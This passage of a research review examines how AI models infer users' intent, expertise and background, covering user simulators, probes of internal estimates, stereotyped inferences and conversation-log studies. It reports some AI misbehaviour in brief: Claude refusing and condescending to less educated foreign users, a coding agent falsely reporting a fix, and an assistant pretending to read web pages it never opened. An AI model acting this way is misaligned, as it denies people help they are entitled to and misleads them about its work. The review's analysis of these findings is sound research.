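Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations in which a program plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people, who played the user in 165 tasks for agents, with 31 simulators run on the same benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style as one another, and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity that people showed. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The simulators also rated the agents more favourably than people did.

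*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) puts simulated users into the situations of about 1,000 real chatbot conversations and reports that the simulated users miss some behaviour specific to particular kinds of task. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a common test design fixes the simulated customer's willingness in advance, so the customer can't decide against the goal. This matters for studying changing intent because real shoppers often change their minds by giving up.

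*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable and concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a simulator could rank assistants correctly and still overstate how often each succeeds.

Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than theirs, because real users misunderstand things, give up, or never supply all the information. But Liu and colleagues note that the simulated user doesn't correct the model's wrong assumptions, though a person who reads a wrong answer will often object. The simulated user also reveals one small detail per turn, which Laban and colleagues concede is unnatural. The drop with real users could therefore be larger or smaller than 39%.

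Dai and colleagues found that simulated shoppers matched real ones, but this doesn't settle the question either, because those shoppers had no reason to change their minds. In Drift-Bench++, a program controls what the user reveals and when the goal changes, and a language model only words the replies. Outside judges could distinguish its five types of user by their messages alone, which shows that the types differ but not that they resemble real people. Zhang and colleagues found similar misstatements and changes of goal in real sessions with a deployed agent, so the situations they simulate do occur, though real users may respond differently to an agent's questions.

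## Can models infer a user's expertise and background?

Two people who ask an assistant the same question may need different answers if one knows the subject and the other doesn't. Models can often tell a person's age, sex or home town from ordinary writing, but there is little evidence that they can judge expertise from a single message. Cues to a user's background also change models' replies even when nobody asks them to adapt, sometimes making the replies worse for the user. The evidence that users benefit from tailored replies is limited, and the largest study of the question is correlational.

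### One question, two people

A nurse might type "Max paracetamol/kg/day, 3 y/o, 14 kg?" while a worried parent types "My little girl is 3 and burning up, how much paracetamol can I give her?" The safe limit is the same for both children, but the nurse probably wants it per kilogram and in one line, while the parent probably wants it in millilitres of the syrup they have, along with the signs that mean the child needs a doctor.

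To serve both the nurse and the parent, a model has to infer from the wording which one is asking, use that inference without an instruction such as "explain this to a layperson", and give each a better answer than the one it would give everyone. A model that could tell the two apart in a quiz might still give them the same answer, and a model that did adapt might simplify the parent's answer so much that it left out the daily limit.

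### What people's writing gives away

The best-known evidence on whether models can infer a person's background comes from online posts. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and had nine models guess attributes such as age, location and income. In one example, a user complained about waiting for a hook turn on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the user was from Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

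GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%). It did worst on income (62.5%) and on the two attributes that matter most for setting the level of an answer, education (67.8%) and occupation (71.6%). Even after a commercial tool had removed names, places, dates and numbers from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

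Staab and colleagues labeled the Reddit users' personal attributes themselves by reading their comments, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web, while GPT-4 had only the text. They did not check their labels with the users, and a guess counted as right if it matched their label, so GPT-4 could not have outscored them. They also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal information, and scored only the labels they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agrees with careful readers when the comments contain clues. GPT-4 would be right less often about a user picked at random.

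Later studies have moved to conversations, but most of these are synthetic. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified users' attributes better than people did in 100 synthetic dialogues. Models may recover traits that another model wrote into a text more easily than people do. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to infer 21 attributes from 240 synthetic counselling conversations. The study couldn't measure the model's accuracy on real counselling conversations because those had no record of the clients' attributes.

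In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026), 15 Japanese users who had each paid for ChatGPT for more than six months asked GPT-5.2 to profile them from their past conversations. They then rated the accuracy of its inferences, giving 72% of the reasoning version's a 5 or 6 out of 6. Ratings were this high for 80% of the inferences about interests but only five of the 11 about family.

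These marks probably overstate how well the model infers. Some inferences may repeat things that users had told it, and people readily accept general descriptions of their personality as accurate. GPT-5.2 inferred a personality for all 15 users, although for seven of them it listed no statement by the user about their personality.

### How a probe works

All these tests ask a model to guess. Researchers can also look for the guess inside an open model, whether or not the model ever states it. As a model processes a conversation, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained on those lists. It gives each number x a weight w, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability:

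s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a probe for "went to college" has learned the weights 1, 0.5 and 2. For a list of only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which gives a probability of about 92%.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained such probes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose lists have 5,120 numbers. They needed conversations with users of known background, so they had language models write 13,900, each portraying a user of a given age, gender, education or social status. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence that began "I think the" and named the attribute in question, then read the numbers at its last word.

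The probes were right for 94% to 98% of synthetic conversations they hadn't been trained on. With 19 real people, they averaged 78% accuracy on age, gender and education after six turns. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. All 19 people had a college degree, so a probe that always answered "college" would have been right about everyone's education.

A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract, but not that the model uses it when writing a reply. The added sentence might prompt the model to form an estimate it wouldn't otherwise make, though probes trained without that sentence were nearly as accurate (91% to 96%).

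Chen and colleagues tested whether the estimate affects replies by changing it. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activity to push its estimate towards, for example, high or low social status, and collected replies to 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched pairs of replies to the two settings 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. The experiment shows that the estimate can change an answer, but not how much it does so in an ordinary chat, because the researchers chose how strongly to alter the estimate.

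One man in the user study kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the probe showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The 78% figure doesn't separate cases like this, where the probe correctly reads a model that has inferred the wrong thing about the user, from cases where the probe misreads the model.

### Judging expertise from a single message

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested whether GPT-4o could tell how much a person knows from one question. GPT-4o rated each question five times, choosing one of five levels from novice to expert, or "unknown". Its ratings were often inconsistent, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another. Other methods were more consistent, but mostly because they answered "unknown" around 90% of the time or took a majority vote.

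This is evidence of inconsistency rather than inaccuracy, because nobody knew the right answers. The questions came from exam collections, not from users, so they held few clues about who might ask them, and "unknown" was often the sensible answer. A real message such as the parent's contains many more clues.

Even so, Cao and Huang are right that wording can mislead, because anyone can paste a technical phrase from a website. Suppose that of 1,000 people who ask about children's paracetamol, 50 are nurses and 950 are parents. Suppose also that 60% of the nurses and 2% of the parents use clinical shorthand. Then 30 nurses and 19 parents use it, and a model that treats everyone who does as a nurse is wrong about 39% of them. Plain wording is a much safer cue, since 931 of the 951 people who use it are parents. (These numbers are invented.)

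Other researchers are looking for better evidence than a single message. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates expertise from the wording of a query and the user's typing behaviour, then adapts its explanation to that estimate. For *RecQuest* (2025), researchers gave people a knowledge questionnaire, compared their scores with their self-ratings, and used the results to grade models' estimates from conversations. One of their methods updates the estimate after each message but never lowers it, so a parent who quotes a leaflet in the first message and then turns out not to understand it would keep the higher rating.

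### Stereotypes as mistaken inferences

A stereotype treats what is typical of a group as true of a person. A model's stereotyped inference can be wrong because the cue is weak, or because the model sticks with it after getting better evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found many inferences from weak cues that could lead to the first kind of error. They trained probes on four open models, using conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class, and then applied the probes to users who mentioned only a name or a job. For Qwen3, the estimated gender for each occupation had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual share of women in that occupation.

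So the model has learned the group's statistics fairly well. If nine in ten nurses were women, a model that assumed our nurse was a woman would usually be right. But the assumption would be useless even when right, because the dose doesn't depend on the nurse's gender.

Models also act on such cues. GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then put the user's favourite sports into the model's memory and had it choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female job. It chose the male job 82.7% of the time after sports associated with men and 62.5% after sports associated with women. They interpret this as the model acting on an inferred gender. Some of the gap could come from a reasonable guess about taste, since people who like boxing might prefer different work from people who like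 dance, whatever their gender.

The second kind of error is easier to establish. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out that Chen and colleagues' synthetic users mostly revealed their background through stereotypes, so nobody can separate the effect of the stereotype from that of the fact. Neplenbroek and colleagues instead built 14,000 conversations from templates, which let them control both. They trained their probes only on introductions and included "no information" as a possible answer.

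When users didn't state their race but asked about stereotypically Asian things such as miso soup, the probe read "Asian" from Gemma 2 in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When asked directly about the user's background, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it described Korean street food and K-pop. A user who asks a model what it assumes about them may therefore get an answer that doesn't match the assumptions in its other replies.

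Some users stated their background at the start and then discussed topics associated with another group, such as a man asking about designing clothes. The probes found the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time. In Gemma, answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points. A user's own statement is far better evidence of their background than the topics they discuss, so these are errors.

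Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct them by pushing the model's estimate towards what the user had said. For users who had said nothing, pushing it towards "no information" didn't work, and the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. All three models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), so larger ones may retain a user's statement better.

### Worse answers for some users

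Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a user's background affects how accurate the answers are. They put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 on science and 817 on common misconceptions. The models didn't have to infer the background, but nobody told them to use it either. In one experiment, the biographies came in pairs that differed in education but shared the same hobbies and similar language. These are the shares of science questions answered correctly:

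| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, little education | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, little education | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude scored 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the educated one, while education made little difference for the American user. GPT-4's scores hardly changed on these questions, though in another experiment all three models did worse on questions about misconceptions for less educated users. Llama's scores fell for every user with a biography, most of all for the educated American and the less educated Iranian. Any extra text may have distracted a model of that size, so its results are weak evidence about prejudice.

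Refusals explain part of Claude's drop. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. It declined to answer a Russian villager's question about ovulation, saying it wasn't related to the topics he had mentioned, like fishing and folk music. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users.

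Some of this may have happened because the models misunderstood the prompt. The biography and question were in one message, and several of Claude's replies are in the villager's voice, such as one saying it has never heard of amniotic eggs because its schooling was mostly practical. In those cases the model seems to have played the user instead of answering him. But other refusals give the user's background as the reason for not answering, and that can't be role-play. The researchers also acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and the models date from 2024.

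The parent in our example could get worse help in the same way. Simpler language would help, but a refusal would not, and neither would a wrong answer to a question the model answers correctly for a nurse.

### Does matching the user's level help?

In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) looked for the benefit in 25,033 real conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo read only the user's messages and rated the user's expertise in the topic on a five-point scale. It then read only the assistant's replies and rated both how expert they were and how much expertise they seemed to expect of the user. A language model also used the conversation to estimate the user's satisfaction on a scale from −100 to 100.

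It rated 64% of the users as novices and 77% of the assistant's contributions as proficient or expert. In 57% of conversations, the replies seemed to address someone more expert than the user, and in only 4% someone less expert. Satisfaction fell when the user knew more than the replies showed, and this gap accounted for 11% of the variation in satisfaction. It mattered only for complex tasks, as these correlations with satisfaction show:

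| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| User more expert than the replies | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Replies addressed to someone less expert than the user | 0.02 | −0.15 |

A correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Users at every level, including novices, were generally more satisfied with expert replies. Users wrote more when the replies were at their own level, which Palta and colleagues take as a sign of engagement, though people also write more when they haven't got what they need.

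This evidence weakly suggests that an assistant that always answered like an expert would please people about as well as one that worked out each user's level. A bad reply both looks inexpert and annoys the user, so reply quality could produce the correlation even if matching the user's level had no effect. The expertise labels are also uncertain. Three of the researchers labelled 150 conversations by hand using three levels and agreed with the model's labels at least 70% of the time. But about 76% of users were in the bottom two of the five levels. If those two make up the lowest of the three, labelling every user a beginner might have produced about as much agreement.

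Satisfaction may also be the wrong measure, because a parent can be pleased with an expert answer and still misread the dose. A better experiment would measure people's knowledge with a questionnaire, as in *RecQuest*, give them explanations at randomly chosen levels, and test what they understood. The explanations would have to differ in content, not just in tone. For this reason, when researchers had models explain the same questions for three levels of education in *ELI-Why* (2025), they told the models to leave out greetings and ornamental words.

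### Infer, ask or leave it alone

Inference takes no effort from the user. One participant in the dashboard study felt strongly about not having to type "all my information over and over again". Inference also works well when the cue is strong, like the parent's plain wording.

Asking users what they know is better than guessing when the cue is weak and the answer depends on their expertise. Cao and Huang built an assistant that asks about the user's knowledge before it answers. In their experiments, its estimates of expertise were nearly three times as accurate after an average of 1.2 questions. The assistant learned what to ask from simulated users, whose expertise the researchers set by hiding part of the knowledge needed to understand the answer. Real novices may overrate themselves, and a worried parent may not want to be questioned before getting an answer.

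Privacy is one reason for models not to infer users' backgrounds. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, argues that users might prefer models not to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs. It adds that a model trying to deceive people would do so better if it had accurate information about them. In the dashboard study, five of the 19 participants felt uncomfortable seeing the model's estimates of them, and seven worried about privacy. Yet the participants rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to control them at 6.0. One said that if the estimate was always there, they would rather see it and adjust it.

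Often the model doesn't need to know who the user is. It could ask "What strength is the syrup you have?" and then give the parent a usable dose without learning the user's job or schooling. It could also skip the question and give the limit per kilogram, a way to convert it to millilitres and the signs that call for a doctor, which would serve both the nurse and the parent.

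## What do real conversation logs show about misread intent?

Users often correct assistants or complain to them in logs of real conversations, but the logs don't show how often an assistant misread what the user wanted. Developers push back on nearly half of a coding agent's turns, and about one in six follow-up messages on a public chat site is critical. Both figures include reactions to wrong facts and poor work, as well as users changing their minds, and they miss users who were misread but said nothing. No study so far gives a rate of misreading that can be compared across years or models.

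### What a log contains

A conversation log contains the user's messages, the model's replies and often the times they were sent. An agent's log also lists the commands the agent ran and the points where the user interrupted it. Some logs link the conversation to its result, such as which lines of the agent's code the user kept. Logs don't record what the user meant, so researchers infer a misreading from what the user did next.

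Linguists who study conversation call a remark that causes a misunderstanding the "trouble source", and they call fixing the misunderstanding "repair". *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) describes the kind of repair most relevant here, in which a speaker hears the reply, realises that the listener misunderstood, and clarifies. This is called third-position repair because it comes after the original remark and the reply.

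Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a page-and-a-half cover letter, and the assistant cuts it to four sentences. The user answers, "I just need it to fit on one page." The trouble source is "shorten", which left the length unclear, and the second message repairs it. The user could have replied differently, and the table gives some possible next messages with the labels they would probably get under the scheme that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) used in *SWE-chat*, a study of developers and coding agents.

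| The user's next message | Label | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| "I just need it to fit on one page." | Correction | Misread intent |
| "I worked there for three years, not five." | Correction | Wrong fact |
| "Actually, let's turn it into an email." | Correction | Change of mind |
| "The last sentence is cut off." | Failure report | Lack of skill |
| "Undo that." | Rejection | Unclear |
| "Great, now send it to the company." | No pushback | Perhaps a mistaken belief that the assistant can send email |
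| No message | None | Unknown |

Three of these messages count as corrections, and only one of the three follows a misreading.

The assistant's response to an objection doesn't establish the cause either. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models maths problems and then questioned their answers, for example with "Are you sure?" A version of DeepSeek-R1 abandoned 31% to 43% of its correct answers, depending on the follow-up question. GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers, but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. So whether an assistant in a log changes its answer doesn't reliably show whether the first answer was right.

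### Developers and coding agents

Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had installed a tool that saves each session alongside the code. The figures here come from the September version of the collection, which was first released in April 2026. The pushback figures cover only Claude Code, which accounts for about 69% of the sessions.

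Users objected to about half of the agent's turns, pushing back on 45.7% and interrupting another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. That count seems to include only questions asked through a dedicated tool, so it may miss those asked in ordinary text.

Some objections clearly follow a misreading. One user asked for an update to a README file, the text that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Other objections have different causes. One agent correctly identified what the user wanted but failed to do it. It reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

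Language models labelled the full collection. To check the labels, two of the researchers separately labelled 90 items for each question, then agreed on 100 reference labels.

| | Researchers agreed | Kappa | Model matched the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback or not | 94.4% | 0.89 | 79% |
| Kind of pushback | 88.9% | 0.83 | 67% |
| Kind of task | 75.6% | 0.71 | 76% |
| Type of user | 78.9% | 0.66 | 69% |

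Baumann and colleagues use "prompt intent" to mean the type of task, such as debugging or writing new code, rather than everything the user wanted from the request.

The two researchers recognised pushback reliably, though they had also written the definitions. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that labelled the full collection was much less reliable. Baumann and colleagues chose it over GPT-5.4, which was right 83% of the time about whether a message was pushback, because each label requires reading the whole session up to that point and the larger model would have cost far more. If the Qwen model mislabels 21% of all messages, the true rate of pushback could be anywhere from 25% to 67%, depending on whether the mistakes overcount or undercount it. The mistakes probably cancel out to some extent, but the instructions told the model to favour the pushback label for doubtful messages containing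 words like "wrong" or "undo", which may have raised the rate. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

The labels describe the form of an objection, not its cause, but other results hint at why users object. Changes in the overall goal probably explain little of it, because users mainly changed direction in only 5% to 8% of sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The most common type of user had a stable goal and kept correcting the details. Some of those corrections must supply preferences that the first request left out. Pushback reached 74% for work on the visual side of websites and apps, where people may not know what they want until they see it.

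Users also often interrupted when the agent had finished its plan but not yet started work. Finishing the plan made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. A written plan shows how the agent has understood the request, so the user can catch a misreading before the agent acts on it.

A session can succeed even when the user objects. A language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and often found that the user had interrupted before the agent delivered anything useful, or that the agent had done something unrelated to the request.

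### Complaints on a public chat site

Most log studies of ordinary chat use WildChat, whose original release has over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Visitors to a website got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their conversations. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. Satisfied users rarely say so, so researchers can learn very little from a neutral message.

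The result depends heavily on what the labelling model is told to look for. Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026), in *OBLIQ-Bench*, used GPT-5.4-nano to check about 508,000 English WildChat conversations from 2025 for assistant errors, and it flagged 2.9% of them. This figure can't be compared directly with the 17%, which is a share of follow-up messages rather than conversations. By contrast, *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) instructed GPT-5.1 to mark a message as dissatisfied if the user "might be feeling dissatisfied", even without any explicit sign. A plain "Give me another version" could count as dissatisfaction under those instructions and as neutral in *WildReward*.

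*WildReward* and *OBLIQ-Bench* don't separate misread intent from other problems, but an older study of reasons for dissatisfaction does so in part. *WildFeedback* (2024) found that dissatisfaction often came from factual errors. These are some of the smaller categories:

| Reason for dissatisfaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Style | 7.0% |
| Too little detail | 5.5% |
| Unrealistic expectation | 4.8% |
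| Request ignored or poorly addressed | 3.9% |

Only the last row is clearly about missing what the user asked for. Complaints about style and detail are harder to classify. A user who complains that an answer is too short may have wanted a long one without saying so, in which case the model missed an unstated wish. Including these two categories raises the share from about 4% to about 16%. The categories describe flaws in the answers, and the same flaw can come from misreading the user or from poor work.

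*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) offers indirect evidence that complaints contain information missing from the first request. In WildChat conversations with negative feedback, an automatic scorer compared the assistant's replies before and after the complaint. It rated the later reply better 74% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 29% of the time when it didn't. The user may have had a wish that nobody could infer from the first request, or may have come up with a new one. The later reply may also have been a short fix that made little sense without the complaint.

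In the same study, a stronger model wrote new replies, some from the original request alone and some from the request and the complaint. The replies written with the complaint won only 44% of comparisons against the others, even when the scorer could see the complaint. Many of the complaints may therefore have been about faults that a better model avoids without being told about them.

### Breakdowns of shared understanding

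Other researchers study grounding, the steps people take to make sure they understand each other, such as asking what someone meant or checking that an answer was useful. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people played the assistant. The language models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and 16 times less likely to make a follow-up request. Conversations in which grounding failed early were more likely to break down later.

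Part of the gap between models and people probably comes from the tasks. People in MultiWOZ handled requests like hotel bookings, which require asking about dates and the number of guests. Much of WildChat is creative writing, where the assistant can always produce something without asking. The link between early and late failures doesn't show that a clarifying question at the start would have saved the conversation, because a vague or difficult request could cause both. But the logs are consistent with the experiments in which agents seldom asked about missing details.

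### When the assistant understood the request

An assistant can understand a request and still annoy the user by refusing it. Some of the negative messages in *WildReward* followed correct refusals of sensitive questions, and the researchers treated them as noise. High satisfaction can also be misleading. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants liked genuine answers best but were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

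Users can also be wrong about what the tool can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 WildChat conversations about Python programming for such mistakes. The WildChat assistant couldn't open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations. A language model flagged 754 conversations that might contain a mistaken expectation, and the researchers checked each one by hand. In 450 of them, or 3.9% of all the conversations searched, the user asked for something that required an ability the assistant lacked, for example by pasting a link and asking it to use what was on the page.

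In such a case, the assistant may know what the user wants but be unable to do it. It openly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and in others it qualified its answer or pretended to do what the user asked. It refused least often when pretending was easiest. A user who gets a plausible summary of a page that the assistant never opened has no reason to complain, so this kind of failure often can't be detected from later messages.

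The 3.9% probably understates users' mistaken expectations, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only eight kinds that show up clearly in the text. In an earlier trial with a longer list, they found possible misconceptions in 50 of 500 conversations, but their labels agreed only moderately (0.52 on a version of kappa for several labellers). They couldn't settle, for instance, whether someone who asks if a program "works" believes the chatbot can run it. However, some of the 450 users may have been testing the assistant with requests they expected to fail.

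### Unclear requests in a deployed agent

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the problems simulated in Drift-Bench++ also occur in practice. They analysed 16,596 sessions from ten weeks on an unnamed commercial agent platform. Two language models from different companies read each session and decided whether a later message from the user repaired, revised or changed the original request. Approvals, answers to the agent's questions and ordinary next steps didn't count.

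Of the sessions on which both models agreed, 23.7% contained such a message. The sessions with such a message also took more tool calls and got lower quality scores. The comparison doesn't show that miscommunication caused either, because long and difficult tasks need more tool calls and give users more chances to revise a request.

This figure comes closer than any other log study's to counting failures of communication about intent, but it isn't a count of the agent's misreadings, because it includes users who changed their minds and users whose requests were too unclear for any reader to get right. It covers only sessions with at least two user messages and leaves out those on which the two models disagreed. The excluded disagreements are likely to be the doubtful cases, so the rate over all sessions could be quite different. Company policy prevents Zhang and colleagues from releasing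 the data, so other researchers can't relabel the sessions to check.

### What logs leave out

The biggest gap in conversation logs is users who say nothing when a response fails them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures. Users are also privately dissatisfied more often than they say so in writing.

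Potts and Sudhof sort failures into eight types, and *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reprints their definitions. One type is a misreading, in which the assistant drifts towards a related but wrong goal and loses the user's specific requirements. Another is a factual error, in which the assistant confidently gives false information and the user accepts it. The 79% covers all eight types, so it isn't a rate for silent misreadings. Because the user gave no sign of the failure, a labeller had to judge that the reply had failed, which for a misread goal means guessing what the goal was.

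Some users stop without explaining why, and others complain first. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, found that open frustration was among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop. Its examples include "thats still wrong" and "ur wrong", and nearly all are about incorrect answers rather than misunderstood requests. Each log ends when the student leaves, so it doesn't show whether they gave up or found the answer elsewhere.

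Baumann and colleagues' collection may also miss the worst misreadings, because the tool doesn't save a session if the developer throws away everything the agent did. The average success rating was 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 59 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and rated zero.

Some users accept a wrong reading of their request, and in a log this looks like success. Developers who left almost all the coding to the agent kept 65% of the code it wrote, compared with 56% for those who shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have served the first group better, or that group may have checked the code less.

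The people in these logs also differ from ordinary users. WildChat visitors were anonymous and had no accounts, and some probably came for the free access to GPT-4. O'Brien and colleagues rejected another large public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, because its site invited people to compare 25 models, almost as a game. Someone comparing models may write a trick question or ask for a poem they don't need, so the request has no real purpose for a model to misread. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' study were early users of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project.

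### Can anyone compare the rates?

In Baumann and colleagues' collection, the rate of pushback from developers stayed about the same from January to September 2026. Agents may still have become better at understanding requests, because the work also changed. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. Developers may have given better agents harder and vaguer tasks, which would keep the rate of pushback up. The mix of agents and projects also changed as the collection grew.

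Figures from different studies are even harder to compare, including those for the same product. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions much less often than Anthropic's researchers had reported. The two studies drew on different users, and they may have counted questions differently.

Potts and Sudhof come closest to a fair comparison of old and new models. They replaced the 2024-era replies in WildChat conversations with replies from three recent leading models, so both sets of models answered the same requests. The failure rate dropped substantially, but the mix of the eight failure types seemed to stay about the same, which would mean that drifting towards the wrong goal became rarer roughly in step with the other failures. However, the people in those conversations never saw the new replies, so nobody knows which replies they would have corrected.

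## Who can say what a user meant?

The person who wrote a request usually knows best what it meant, but most of the tests described so far relied on researchers or other outside readers to guess the meaning. Outside readers are often wrong, and in studies that compare them with models, the models do about as well or slightly better. In one study, chatbot users wrote private notes on why they sent their messages. Leading models' guesses only partly matched the notes, but the study didn't test human readers. Users' own accounts are also imperfect, because people sometimes discover what they want only when they see an answer.

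### Two readers with the same wrong idea

Suppose that 100 people each upload an essay and write "Can you check this?" Half of them want corrections to their spelling and grammar, and the other half want to know whether their argument works. Two third-party annotators read every message and essay and label what the person wanted. Both assume that an essay that looks finished only needs proofreading. These are invented results:

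| | 50 people who wanted proofreading | 50 people who wanted comments on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators chose "proofreading" | 45 | 35 |
| Both chose "comments" | 1 | 11 |
| The annotators disagreed | 4 | 4 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 messages. Each chose "proofreading" 84 times, so they would agree on about 73 messages by chance. Their kappa is 0.70, which many researchers would accept. But both annotators are wrong about 36 of the 92 messages. If each is right about half of the eight messages on which they disagree, each is right about only 60 of the 100. Kappa between either annotator and the people who wrote the messages is then 0.20. Adding a third annotator and taking the majority vote wouldn't correct the 36 shared errors, because the first two would still outvote the third.

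Agreement between annotators measures reliability, which is whether they apply the labels in the same way. If two readers disagree on 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so they average at least 20 mistakes each. But readers who agree can still both be wrong. The high kappa for developers' pushback in *SWE-chat* is evidence only that the two researchers shared a definition of pushback, not that they knew what the developers had wanted.

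### Asking people while they chat

Jin and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the users themselves. The 1,058 people who wrote private notes for ThoughtTrace came from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each spent up to ten minutes on each of two tasks with one of 20 models, without knowing which, and typed their reasons and reactions into separate boxes. The collection has 2,155 conversations, 17,058 messages (counting both sides) and 10,174 notes, so at least 40% of the messages have no note. About three-quarters of the notes are between 4 and 20 tokens long.

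GPT-5.4 rated how much of each note the user's message already conveyed, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything). Notes on the reasons behind a message averaged 3.22, and notes on reactions to the assistant's previous reply averaged 2.00. Users therefore state some of their reasons but mostly leave out their opinion of the assistant. Much of what they leave out is praise, since 72% of the reactions expressed plain approval.

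Three models then tried to guess the notes. To guess a reason, a model read the conversation up to the user's message and wrote one sentence from the user's point of view. To guess a reaction, it read the conversation up to the assistant's reply, plus the user's next message if there was one. A different model compared the guess with the note and scored the match from 1 to 5, where 2 means a vague connection and 3 means the guess was partly right but missed the main point.

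| | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

GPT-5.4 graded the other two models and they graded GPT-5.4, so it may have come last only because its graders were stricter. The gap between Gemini and Claude on reactions is a fairer comparison because GPT-5.4 graded both.

In one of the failures that Jin and colleagues describe, which scored 1, a beginner asked how to start a motorcycle, then what the switches do, and then "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 guessed that the user wanted to know whether the licence test covers the switches. According to the note on this case, the user was worried about getting arrested and about the safety of learning alone, so the question seems to have been whether a rider needs a licence at all. Many people would probably have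 made the same guess, because "it" comes right after an explanation of the switches.

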